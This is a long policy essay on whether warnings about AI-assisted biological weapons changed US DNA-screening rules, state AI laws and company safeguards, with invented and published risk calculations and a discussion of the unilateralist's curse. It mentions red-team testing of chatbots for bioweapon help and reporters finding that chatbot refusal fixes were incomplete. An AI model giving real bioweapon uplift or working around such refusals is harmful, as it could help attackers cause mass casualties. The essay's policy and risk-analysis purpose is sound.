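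Casagrande's firm had been testing chatbots for their developers since February of that year, as Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, later told a Senate forum. Anthropic let him brief the government on what he found. He asked Kevin Esvelt to buy the synthetic DNA, which was easy to get and harmless without skilled laboratory work. (Bloomberg's account has Claude suggesting the pathogen, whereas The New York Times says that Esvelt consulted ChatGPT.)

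A chemist who blogs as Chemjobber (2024) quoted Bloomberg's story at length in *Biological weapons from AI?* and wrote that it is easy to fool non-scientists and that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak. This is a fair criticism of the box as evidence of what chatbots can do, since nobody had attempted the hard part. The box was somewhat better evidence about the companies that sell DNA, although even a careful seller would approve a customer like a professor at MIT.

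William Cohen used a similar prop, a bag of sugar, but he held it up on television, where al-Qaeda's leaders could hear about it. Casagrande's box alarmed a room full of officials but didn't reach the news until Bloomberg published the story more than a year later, in August 2024.

### An old remedy in a new order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, about six months after the demonstration. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists what the order required on biology. The Department of Homeland Security had to assess how AI might increase chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and the Department of Defense had to commission a study of AI and biological risk. Developers of models trained on biological data had to report to the government at a lower level of computing power than other developers. The White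 House science office had to write rules for how DNA sellers check customers and the sequences they order. Federally funded scientists would then have to buy from sellers that followed the rules.

The evidence that Casagrande's box led to any of this is circumstantial. The order covered the same two subjects, AI and mail-order DNA, and came from the same White House, but many other people were pressing for the same thing. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, list US actions on DNA screening by date. Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman, wrote to the White House about AI and biosecurity in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Members of Congress introduced two Senate bills and a House bill on DNA screening on 18 and 21 July 2023, before Amodei's public testimony on 25 July, so his warning may have helped those bills but cannot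 have prompted them.

The remedy was also much older than the chatbots. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey of RAND, 2026) describes it as the product of a long series of reactions to events. Scientists who built a virus from scratch in 2002 told The New York Times that they meant it as a warning about terrorists. In June 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a short, deliberately harmless piece of a notorious virus's DNA and had it sent to a house in London. That summer, seven DNA companies formed a consortium to agree on precautions, partly because they wanted sensible rules in place before anything bad happened. In December a federal advisory board recommended common screening standards and a rule that federally funded scientists buy only from sellers that met them.

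The Guardian's story is a fairly good example of publicity working, though scientists and companies had already discussed screening at a conference that May. The government moved more slowly, issuing guidance in 2010 that was voluntary even for the scientists it funded. It first ordered a rule for those scientists in 2023, almost seventeen years after its own advisers had recommended one.

This is probably the best evidence that alarm about AI achieved something. Quiet expert advice had produced voluntary guidance, while the mandatory rule came in an order about AI, which CSET thought might surprise readers. Mehta and Hopkins explain the change using political scientist John Kingdon's model, in which governments act when a recognised problem, a workable solution and favourable politics coincide. Alarm about AI helped get the problem recognised, but so did COVID-19, which had made biosecurity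 a prominent concern. DNA companies helped make the politics favourable by asking for rules that would also bind their less careful competitors.

None of this shows that the warnings had to be public. A president can sign an order after a private briefing, and in 2023 White House officials were hearing both public and private warnings.

### What became of the order

The White House science office (OSTP) published its screening rules, the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, in April 2024 and described them as a way of managing the risks of AI. The first stage would have taken effect on 26 April 2025 and the second in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. But President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which left the rules without a clear legal basis. In May he signed an order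 on the safety of biological research that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the rules.

The new U.S. DNA screening policy took eighteen months, and the White House issued it on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it as stronger than the old one in several ways. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test the screening software instead of relying on sellers' claims. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding for up to five years. The policy still covers only people who receive federal money for life sciences, and it takes full effect in October 2027, nearly 21 years after the advisory board's recommendation.

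The scientists who had given some of the warnings were cautiously pleased. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science, quotes Esvelt as saying the policy will make DNA harder to misuse, though he thinks some of its key wording is vague. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do the work.

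Several things could have prompted the November policy. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) says the policy takes account of how AI and biology are converging. The AI companies' open letter had appeared five months earlier. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reported that OpenAI had recently held several private briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies. The article also noted that the policy was a year overdue, and embarrassment over the delay may have led officials to finish it. But an order concerned largely with risky laboratory research had required the policy by August 2025, so some version of it might have appeared without the letter, the briefings or the article.

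The rules also apply mainly to DNA sellers and their customers. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has passed no broad law on AI in biology. Three years of warnings about chatbots have therefore led to more federal regulation of DNA sales than of chatbots.

### Plans, state laws and bills since 2025

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens, and it called for enforceable DNA screening at institutions that receive federal research money. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* says the screening provision was one of the centre's main recommendations. The centre had made its case that March in a written reply to a government consultation, a public warning that hardly anyone outside the field would have read. OpenAI also briefed the administration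 that summer, and hosted more than 50 government experts for a meeting on biological defence.

California's SB 53 has the clearest link to what companies had disclosed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. In their final report, in June 2025, they said that evidence that AI could help novices with biological and other weapons had grown in the previous few months, and they cited test results that OpenAI and Anthropic had published about their own models. Those results came from technical documents, which are among the least sensational of the warnings. The legislature drew on the group's recommendations, and the law's opening findings list biological attacks among the possible catastrophes.

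The origins of New York's RAISE Act are harder to trace. Its sponsor in the state assembly, Alex Bores, had introduced a bill on DNA screening in January 2025, months before the companies announced that particular products might be dangerous, so those announcements evidently didn't prompt his interest. Both state laws also deal with dangers unrelated to biology, such as AI systems that escape human control, so warnings about biology deserve only part of the credit.

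*Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that David Sacks, an opponent of Anthropic, called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" in the same post that accused it of "fear-mongering". Sacks had an interest in portraying the state laws as one company's scheme. He was also replying to an essay about AI's general direction by Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, so his remark is weak evidence of what warnings about biology achieved.

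Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill in January 2026 that would require DNA sellers to screen orders from all customers, including private ones. Cotton's office, in *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), presents the bill as a way to keep biotechnology from "bad actors", replace outdated policy and preserve American leadership. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, emphasizes AI more. Writing for the group in *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, Rocco says the bill responds to growing concern that AI makes dangerous sequences easier to design and obtain. A separate summary by the group (2026) traces the bill to earlier bills, both presidents' orders and a letter from five members of Congress from each party.

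That letter, sent in April 2024 and published by the Office of Representative Julia Brownley (2024), cites AI as a reason for screening but says that building a virus from synthetic DNA is "still not straightforward in practice". A later letter to the White House, from the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026), relies on published studies of AI-designed toxins and proteins. Legislators tend to justify acting by citing research, earlier policies and one another.

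The open letter of June 2026 was more public, but lawmakers didn't need it to learn about the danger. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* says the letter mattered because it showed that people who disagree about almost everything else in AI agree about screening. It signaled to legislators that supporting the bill was politically safe. By mid-November Congress had passed neither the Cotton–Klobuchar bill nor a similar House bill, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative was already asking for a combined version in the next Congress.

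| Action | Reasons on record | Quieter influences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | AI might help people make biological weapons | Casagrande's private demonstration; years of expert advice | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | AI might help malicious people make pathogens | A consultation reply from Johns Hopkins; OpenAI's briefings | The November 2026 policy carries out its screening provision |
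| SB 53, September 2025 | An expert group's report, which used companies' published test results | Support from Anthropic | Law in California |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | Catastrophic harm, including from biological weapons | The sponsor's earlier interest in DNA screening | Law in New York |
| Cotton–Klobuchar bill, January 2026 | Bad actors and outdated policy; supporters add AI | DNA companies that want equal rules | Not passed |
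| National screening policy, November 2026 | The convergence of AI and biology; an order on research safety | OpenAI's briefings | Full force in October 2027 |

Speeches by American chief executives are reported almost everywhere, so comparing countries gives a partial test of how much loud warnings matter. In Britain, Rishi Sunak gave prominent warnings as prime minister, and the government issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2024. The European Commission proposed a compulsory system in December 2025. China and India have no national screening policy. Mehta and Hopkins think the pattern depends on the size of each country's market and on informal contacts between officials, who can pass on an idea without publicity.

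### What AI companies changed

Companies' precautions on biology began with private work. Casagrande said in a statement to the Senate that his firm had attacked developers' models to find weaknesses, built tests for later versions and helped write biosecurity policies. Relman's confidential testing also led to some new protections.

The clearest changes associated with press coverage are the chatbot refusals that The New York Times described in April 2026. A Google spokesperson said the company's newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions in the transcripts, including one about making a virus. Esvelt said Anthropic had changed Claude's filters to block discussion of a particular threat to agriculture. The chatbot refused similar questions from the newspaper, but the reporters found that the fix was incomplete.

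Both companies had made these changes before the article came out, so its readers' reactions cannot have caused them. The prospect of bad publicity might have, because a reporter's questions give a company a strong reason to fix what it can before publication. But Google may just have released a better model in the meantime, or Anthropic may have acted because an expert it knew had complained. If so, sending Esvelt's transcripts to the companies privately would have done as much good.

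### What the warnings did not prevent

The US government cut the staff and money it had devoted to biological defence despite the warnings. By the end of Biden's term, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biosecurity. After Trump returned, at times nobody there worked on it full time, three former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer. Those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from RAND. The administration also removed the entire staff of the White House pandemic office, then revived the office in spring 2026, when Ebola was spreading in Africa.

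Federal budget requests for biodefence, which the president submits to Congress, fell by nearly half in 2025, according to The New York Times. The Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank in Washington, found that actual spending peaked in 2024 and fell only slightly the next year, though the administration was proposing further cuts. A White House official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the administration's commitment was "clear and ongoing" and that Biden's screening policy had been inadequate despite the size of his staff.

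Much of this happened during general cuts to the federal government, and it doesn't show that officials had heard the warnings and dismissed them. The same administration put biosecurity in its AI plan, and Trump told the United Nations in 2025 that he wanted to prevent disasters involving biological weapons. The warnings have done better at winning statements and rules than money. DNA screening costs a government comparatively little because sellers and laboratories pay for most of it, but the White House still made NIST's new duties "subject to the availability of funding".

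Officials changed their minds about AI more quickly when a model's abilities were easy to check. The administration had opposed most safety testing until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved extremely good at hacking. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* cites that model as the reason officials began to consider reviewing new systems before release. Anyone with the right skills can confirm that a software flaw is real, but it isn't safe to test whether a chatbot's help is good enough by letting a novice make a weapon. Warnings about biology therefore have to rely on substitutes such as written tests and Casagrande's unassembled ingredients.

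### The case against alarm

Some critics think governments acted on too little evidence. Aidan Peppin and colleagues, in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), found much of the research speculative or weak in its methods and concluded that the models available at the time did not pose an immediate risk. The Washington think tank CNAS, in *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), also judged that AI had so far made only a marginal difference. By then the White House had issued an executive order and a set of screening rules.

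CNAS recommended stronger DNA screening and regular testing of AI models anyway. Screening would help against an attacker who had never used a chatbot, and the rules take years to come into force. The successor to Biden's order takes full effect four years after the original. At that pace, a government that had waited for the stronger evidence of 2026 would finish in 2030. These reasons support acting early on measures that are cheap and useful in any case. They would not justify expensive or intrusive measures aimed only at chatbots, for which the quality of the evidence matters much more.

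A second group of critics worries about the consequences of exaggeration. The defence analyst Al Mauroni argues that it misdirects policy, and Peter Bergen gives Iraq as an example. Bush administration officials justified the 2003 invasion by telling the public that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons, which did not exist. Bergen takes the AI warnings seriously, but they could lead to a milder version of the same mistake if governments focused money and attention on amateurs using AI and neglected hostile states, laboratory accidents and natural epidemics. CNAS says that policymakers have historically underrated the danger from well-intentioned scientists' routine work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told Science that DNA screening is necessary but only one tool among many, and that vaccines and hospital preparedness deserve more money because they help whether an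 outbreak is natural or deliberate.

People who give warnings can reply that they often ask for wider biological defences too. Anthropic's policy proposals of June 2026, for example, include measures to help society withstand biological threats as well as rules for developers. But governments may adopt only part of a broad programme. The part of the agenda most closely associated with AI survived the change of president, while the pandemic office lost its staff. This is roughly what one would expect if Mauroni is right, though the wider cuts explain it at least as well.

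The third objection is that repeated warnings become less persuasive. CNAS reports that sceptics already point to decades of "chronic warnings" without a major attack. In September 2023 Sunak feared that there was only a "small window" before AI transformed what bioterrorists could do, and people who remember such remarks may pay less attention to the next warning. The usual reply is that precautions prevented the disaster, which may be true, but people could also say this after a false alarm.

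Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on DNA screening from 2006 to 2018 and eighteen from 2022 to early 2026. Of the eighteen, three came in 2022, all before ChatGPT's release, followed by four in 2023, seven in 2024, three in 2025 and one in the first months of 2026. The number fell in 2025, the year companies began to warn about their own products. A new president hostile to AI regulation is a more obvious explanation for the fall than officials tiring of the subject. Because a letter from one member of Congress counts the same as an executive order, the fall from seven to three may also mean very little.

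### Telling the government first

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. Three days before the announcement, according to The Record, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer standards. The private warning probably prompted that advice, which would mean officials acted on the warning before the public knew about it.

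Anthropic had taken a similar approach in April with the hacking abilities of Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) describes how Anthropic kept the model from the public, briefed the government and worked with a group of companies to fix the flaws the model had found. Anthropic also published a detailed account of the model, so the public learned about the danger while defenders were already dealing with it.

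Researchers at Microsoft used AI to design digital versions of thousands of toxins and found that the software DNA sellers use to screen orders missed many of them. They worked on a patch, then described both the problem and the patch in *Science* in October 2025. The paper gave legislators something to cite, and a would-be attacker who read it would have learned about a weakness that defenders had already reduced.

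The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants public statements about DNA sellers to follow a related principle, "strategic ambiguity", which is one of its goals for 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) defines this as leaving enough uncertainty that a bad actor cannot easily tell which sellers might let an order through. Advocates can still tell Congress that the law has a gap, and how big it is, without revealing which sellers those are.

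This approach works better for problems that can be fixed. Replacements for the weak cryptography already exist, and Microsoft's researchers could improve a piece of software. But no patch will stop a chatbot from being useful to biologists, and a private briefing can do little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Announcing a weakness also attracts attention, even when the method is withheld. Skilled codebreakers now know that there is something to find, much as a would-be attacker learns from a general warning that chatbots may help.

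Private warnings are also hard for outsiders to check. When a company briefs officials privately, it chooses what they see, and a critic like Chemjobber cannot point out that the test tubes are weaker evidence than they seem. Officials can also ignore a private warning without anyone knowing. A law that binds private DNA customers needs votes in Congress, and legislators have to give the public a reason for it.

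A briefing is also useful only if somebody in government understands it. In 2023, Casagrande showed his box to a room full of officials. If he had returned two years later, he might have found nobody at the White House whose only job was biosecurity.

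## Weighing a warning's benefit against its risk

A warning saves lives only if it makes some protective policy more likely, and often it won't. It can encourage an attacker whether or not any policy follows. Counting nothing but lives, a warning is worth giving if:

(rise in the chance of a protective policy × deaths the policy would prevent) > (added attempts × added deaths per attempt)

Suppose that biological attacks cause 10,000 expected deaths a year, an average over many years with hardly any deaths and a rare year with a huge number. A policy would prevent 5 per cent of them, or 500 a year, and a warning raises the chance that a government adopts the policy by 2 percentage points. (All of these figures are invented.) The warning then saves ten lives a year on average:

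0.02 × 500 = 10

If the policy lasts ten years, it saves 100 lives. Suppose the warning also leads one attacker to try a biological attack instead of a conventional one, adding 97 expected deaths, as in the earlier example of a diverted attacker. The warning then saves a net three lives, a difference too small to be meaningful given how rough the inputs are.

| Change to the example | Lives the policy saves | Deaths the warning adds | Balance |
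|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 97 | +3 |
| The policy's chance rises by 1 point, not 2 | 50 | 97 | −47 |
| The policy lasts five years | 50 | 97 | −47 |
| The policy prevents 10% of deaths | 200 | 97 | +103 |
| The warning adds two attempts | 100 | 194 | −94 |
| The warning adds 0.1 attempts | 100 | 9.7 | +90.3 |
| The added attacker would otherwise have attacked nobody | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| The biological attempt has a 0.00001 chance of success, not 0.001 | 100 | −2 | +102 |

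Halving or doubling almost any input reverses the answer, and nobody knows any of the inputs to within a factor of two. The policy may not last the assumed ten years, since Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. The estimate of one added attempt per warning may be far too high, since there have been many warnings since 2023 and no visible surge of attempts.

### Replacing the invented baseline

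At least the 10,000 deaths can give way to a published estimate. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considered one kind of attacker, a person or group of up to five people who build a virus and start an epidemic that kills at least 10,000. Luca Righetti works at GovAI, a non-profit that studies the governance of AI. His model multiplies six factors:

expected deaths a year = people × laboratory success × practical success × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

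The first factor is the number of people who could afford the equipment. Righetti divided them into about 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others. Laboratory success is the share who could build a known virus if nobody interfered. Practical success is the share of those who could also get the materials and avoid the police. To estimate the attempt rate, he looked at past plots and at rare crimes such as attempts to assassinate American presidents. He gave each factor a range, then had a computer draw a value from each range and multiply the values together, repeating this 100,000 times.

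The middle result was 2,000 deaths a year, with a 90 per cent range from 146 to 35,000. Righetti then imagined AI that let an extra 10 per cent of science graduates build a virus and also helped attackers write satisfactory plans. With no new safeguards, the middle result rose to 14,000, with a range from 1,200 to 305,000.

Six experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and gave their own figures. The experts included Rocco Casagrande, who took the test tubes to the White House, and Gary Ackerman, a co-author of *Going Viral*. The table shows the results under each baseline for the invented policy, which still prevents 5 per cent of deaths for ten years and becomes 2 percentage points more likely.

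| Estimate | Deaths a year at baseline | Lives saved in ten years | Deaths a year with the imagined AI | Lives saved in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, low end | 146 | 1.5 | 1,200 | 12 |
| Righetti, middle | 2,000 | 20 | 14,000 | 140 |
| Righetti, high end | 35,000 | 350 | 305,000 | 3,050 |
| All eleven reviewers, median | 2,000 | 20 | 8,000 | 80 |
| The six experts, median | 5,000 | 50 | 7,000 | 70 |

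If each added attempt still kills 97 people, the warning does more harm than good at Righetti's middle baseline estimate, but more good than harm with the AI he imagines. His range of estimates is wide enough that either result is possible in both cases. If the reviewers' median estimates are right, the warning would be harmful even with the AI. But the reviewers disagreed enormously, and the experts' typical low and high figures for the baseline were 58 and 237,000.

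The reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before they answered, so the medians are less reassuring than they look. Other specialists disagree about far more basic quantities. Righetti thinks about 89,000 people worldwide could already build a virus and avoid being caught for long enough. Second Thoughts cites one expert who estimates that tens of thousands of Americans could misuse viral genomes and another who estimates fewer than a hundred.

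The inequality also needs an average, and Righetti's median is lower than the average because a few enormous epidemics pull the average up. If his results follow the skewed distribution that multiplying uncertain estimates usually produces, the average baseline is about 8,000 deaths a year, not far from the hypothetical 10,000. His estimate also leaves out attacks by states and larger groups, and attacks with weapons that don't spread from person to person. The same policy might stop some of these attacks.

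### Counting attempts instead of deaths

So far the baseline has changed while the cost of an added attempt has stayed at 97 lives. That isn't quite fair. If biological attacks are deadlier than people think, the policy saves more lives, but each attacker whom the warning encourages also kills more. When the added attackers resemble the existing ones and would otherwise have attacked nobody, the deaths per attempt appear on both sides of the inequality and cancel out:

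rise in the policy's chance × share prevented × years × usual attempts a year > added attempts

With the invented figures, the first three terms come to 0.01:

0.02 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.01

The warning is then worth giving only if it adds less than 1 per cent of a normal year's attempts, however deadly those attempts are. This test is harder to pass than the first example suggested, because an average of 10,000 deaths a year at 100 deaths per attempt implies 100 attempts a year, whereas the historical count is about one. At one attempt a year, a hundred such warnings would do more harm than good if together they led to more than one extra attempt.

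The added attackers probably wouldn't resemble the existing ones, though. Righetti's central figures imply that about 49,000 of the 200 million people without a science degree could build and release a virus, that a release has a 20 per cent chance of starting an epidemic, and that an epidemic kills 2.5 million on average. An attempt by a typical member of this group would therefore cost about 120 expected deaths:

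(49,000 ÷ 200,000,000) × 0.2 × 2,500,000 ≈ 120

The same calculation gives 2,500 expected deaths per attempt by a science graduate and about 73,000 per attempt by someone with a doctorate in laboratory biology. A warning's benefit of 100 lives would be cancelled if it added almost one attempt by a person without a science degree, a 1 in 25 chance of an attempt by a science graduate, or a 1 in about 730 chance of an attempt by the biologist. The biologist would probably learn the least from a general warning, which counts in its favour.

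### Righetti's allowance for publicity

The attempt rate is the factor a warning would change, and Righetti found it especially hard to estimate. Some specialists he consulted thought the true number of people in the United States who set out to use one toxin was more than thirty times what public records show. He notes that extensive media coverage might make epidemic terrorism more prominent in attackers' minds, as some studies have found for suicides and public shootings.

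He also estimated an effect close to the one that critics of warnings fear. In a footnote, he doubled the attempt rate for everyone without a biology doctorate in the scenario with better AI, because people who know that AI greatly improves their chances may be more willing to try. On his central inputs, this doubling accounts for about 5,500 of the 14,000 deaths a year in that scenario, or roughly two-fifths.

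The hypothetical policy would save 14 lives a year in the same scenario. A warning that caused 1/400 of the doubling would cancel that benefit. But the doubling is Righetti's judgement, not based on any measurement, and it covers everything that might teach people what AI can do, including the company's advertising and using the chatbot. If public warnings supply a tenth of that knowledge and there have been a few hundred of them, a typical warning causes a few ten-thousandths of the doubling, well below 1/400.

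### How much a policy could prevent

A policy that prevents 5 per cent of deaths is modest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert estimated that if AI let half of non-experts build a virus, the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be 1.25 per cent a year. That estimate fell by 68 per cent, to 0.4 per cent, if AI companies stopped people from getting round their safeguards and the law made DNA sellers screen orders and customers.

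If a warning made a policy this effective just 0.2 points more likely, it would save 136 lives over ten years at the invented baseline:

0.002 × 0.68 × 10,000 × 10 = 136

The experts were judging a far more ambitious package than the American rules of November 2026. It included screening in all major economies and keeping the most advanced models closed. A single speech or article is unlikely to raise the chances of that package by even 0.2 points. Still, the calculation suggests that the measures a warning proposes matter as much as how frightening it is. An alarming article that proposes nothing adds little to the left side of the inequality.

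Forecasts like these deserve some suspicion, because forecasters have been wrong in both directions. Most of the institute's respondents expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the opposite mistake in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked 77 people to predict the result of Active Site's laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of novices with AI would finish the core tasks, but only about 5 per cent did.

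After they learned this, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including accidents, fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The median would have risen to 0.7 per cent if a trial had found that AI made novices five times as successful. In the first round, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold spread. Some of these forecasters put the baseline risk high enough to justify almost any warning that might persuade a legislature to act, while others put it so low that a policy could prevent very little.

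### A secret that comes out ten years early

Bakerlee and Alexanian give an example in which careless talk seems extremely harmful. A weapon design is published ten years early, which exposes the world to it for 30 years instead of 20. They suppose that the design accounts for 5 per cent of the risk of a biological catastrophe over those 30 years, and conclude that publication could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk.

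The last step is wrong. Half of 5 per cent is 2.5 per cent of the existing risk, not 2.5 percentage points. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe over 30 years is 10 per cent. The design accounts for a twentieth of that, or 0.5 points, and publishing it early adds half as much again:

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The chance rises from 10 per cent to 10.25 per cent, not to 12.5 per cent as their figure implies, which would be an increase ten times as large. Their figure would be right only if a catastrophe were otherwise certain, or if they had meant that the design alone carries a 5 per cent chance of causing one. Adding even a quarter of a percentage point to the risk by publishing a blog post would be terrible, so their advice to keep such designs private still holds.

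A general warning about chatbots is less risky than the imagined design because it gives a capable attacker only a reason to look, rather than something to build, and because its message, unlike the design, is not secret. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of decisions about releasing open-weight AI, measures the risk of release by how long withholding would delay each actor. Withholding a general warning would now cause almost no delay for anyone who follows the news.

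Warnings also differ in their benefits. Bakerlee and Alexanian think the best response to a specific biological threat is often something broad, such as cleaner indoor air or better protective equipment. People can argue for those measures without describing any particular weapon. In early 2024, they judged the published tests of chatbots fairly responsible because the tests concerned known dangers and could lead to action by developers, or by policymakers who were already considering it.

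Many warnings fall between a general alarm and a weapon design. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted to share the broad findings of risk studies widely and reserve detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Some suggested giving organisations different levels of detail, according to their legal duties and security clearance. Restricting the details keeps most of a warning's benefit, because a legislator seldom needs them to vote for a law, and removes the most serious part of the risk.

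### When the most optimistic person decides

Even people who agree on the inequality will put different numbers into it. If any one of them can publish alone, the person with the rosiest numbers decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem and worked out how quickly it grows. They assume that everybody involved wants what is best for the world and that each person judges independently, with some error. If publication would in fact do harm, and each person has a chance p of wrongly thinking it would do good, the chance that at least one of N people makes the mistake and publishes is:

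1 − (1 − p)^N

In one of their examples, publication is moderately harmful and each person has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. With four people, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent. Nobody has to be reckless or selfish for this to happen. Bakerlee and Alexanian make the same point about dangerous ideas in biology. Twenty-four discoverers may keep quiet, but if the twenty-fifth shares the idea, it cannot be taken back.

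People do seem to behave this way. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers and AI researchers. Participants usually acted when their own information made acting look slightly better than doing nothing, even though others might have known more. They were more careful when only a few people could act and those people knew the stakes were high, because nobody wanted sole responsibility for a disaster.

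A person can partly avoid the unilateralist's curse without consulting anyone. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply to the original paper, argues that someone about to act alone should ask why nobody else has. If others had the same opportunity and stayed silent, they probably thought it was a bad idea, which is evidence against acting. Bostrom and colleagues had already made a similar suggestion, along with pooling information or holding a vote. They also concede that acting alone may have had better results historically than their theory would predict. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them would probably have voted against it.

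Most of whatever harm the curse could cause through the general message that AI makes biological weapons easier to build has already happened, because the model assumes that the first disclosure determines the outcome, and that came in 2023. Hardly anyone is silent now, so other people's silence is no longer evidence against speaking. A milder problem remains. Each new warning adds a little benefit and a little harm, and people who overestimate the benefit keep issuing more. If 500 people could each issue another warning that does more harm than good, and 16 per cent of them misjudge it, the public gets 80 warnings too many, though each may do very little damage.

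Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think researchers deciding whether to publish should ignore arguments like "one more warning can't hurt after hundreds of others" and ask what they would want everyone in their field to do. That argument also weakens the case that another warning would help. If would-be attackers have already heard the message, so have most legislators, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a warning is redundant when defenders already know about the problem. A speaker who assumes for this reason that a warning will lead to no additional attempts can't also claim that it will raise the chance of a law by 2 points, unless it brings legislators something that attackers have no use for, such as a new test result, a draft bill or an unexpected ally.

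The unilateralist's curse still applies fully to details that have not been made public. Several people may know which pathogen a chatbot discussed with Relman, and anyone with similar access to an unprotected model could produce transcripts like the ones Esvelt withheld. The more people who hold such material, the more likely it is that one of them will decide the public needs to see it. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about journalists, since only one outlet has to publish a story for it to become public. An editor with a transcript that other newspapers have seen but not printed therefore has good reason to consult one of them before publishing it.
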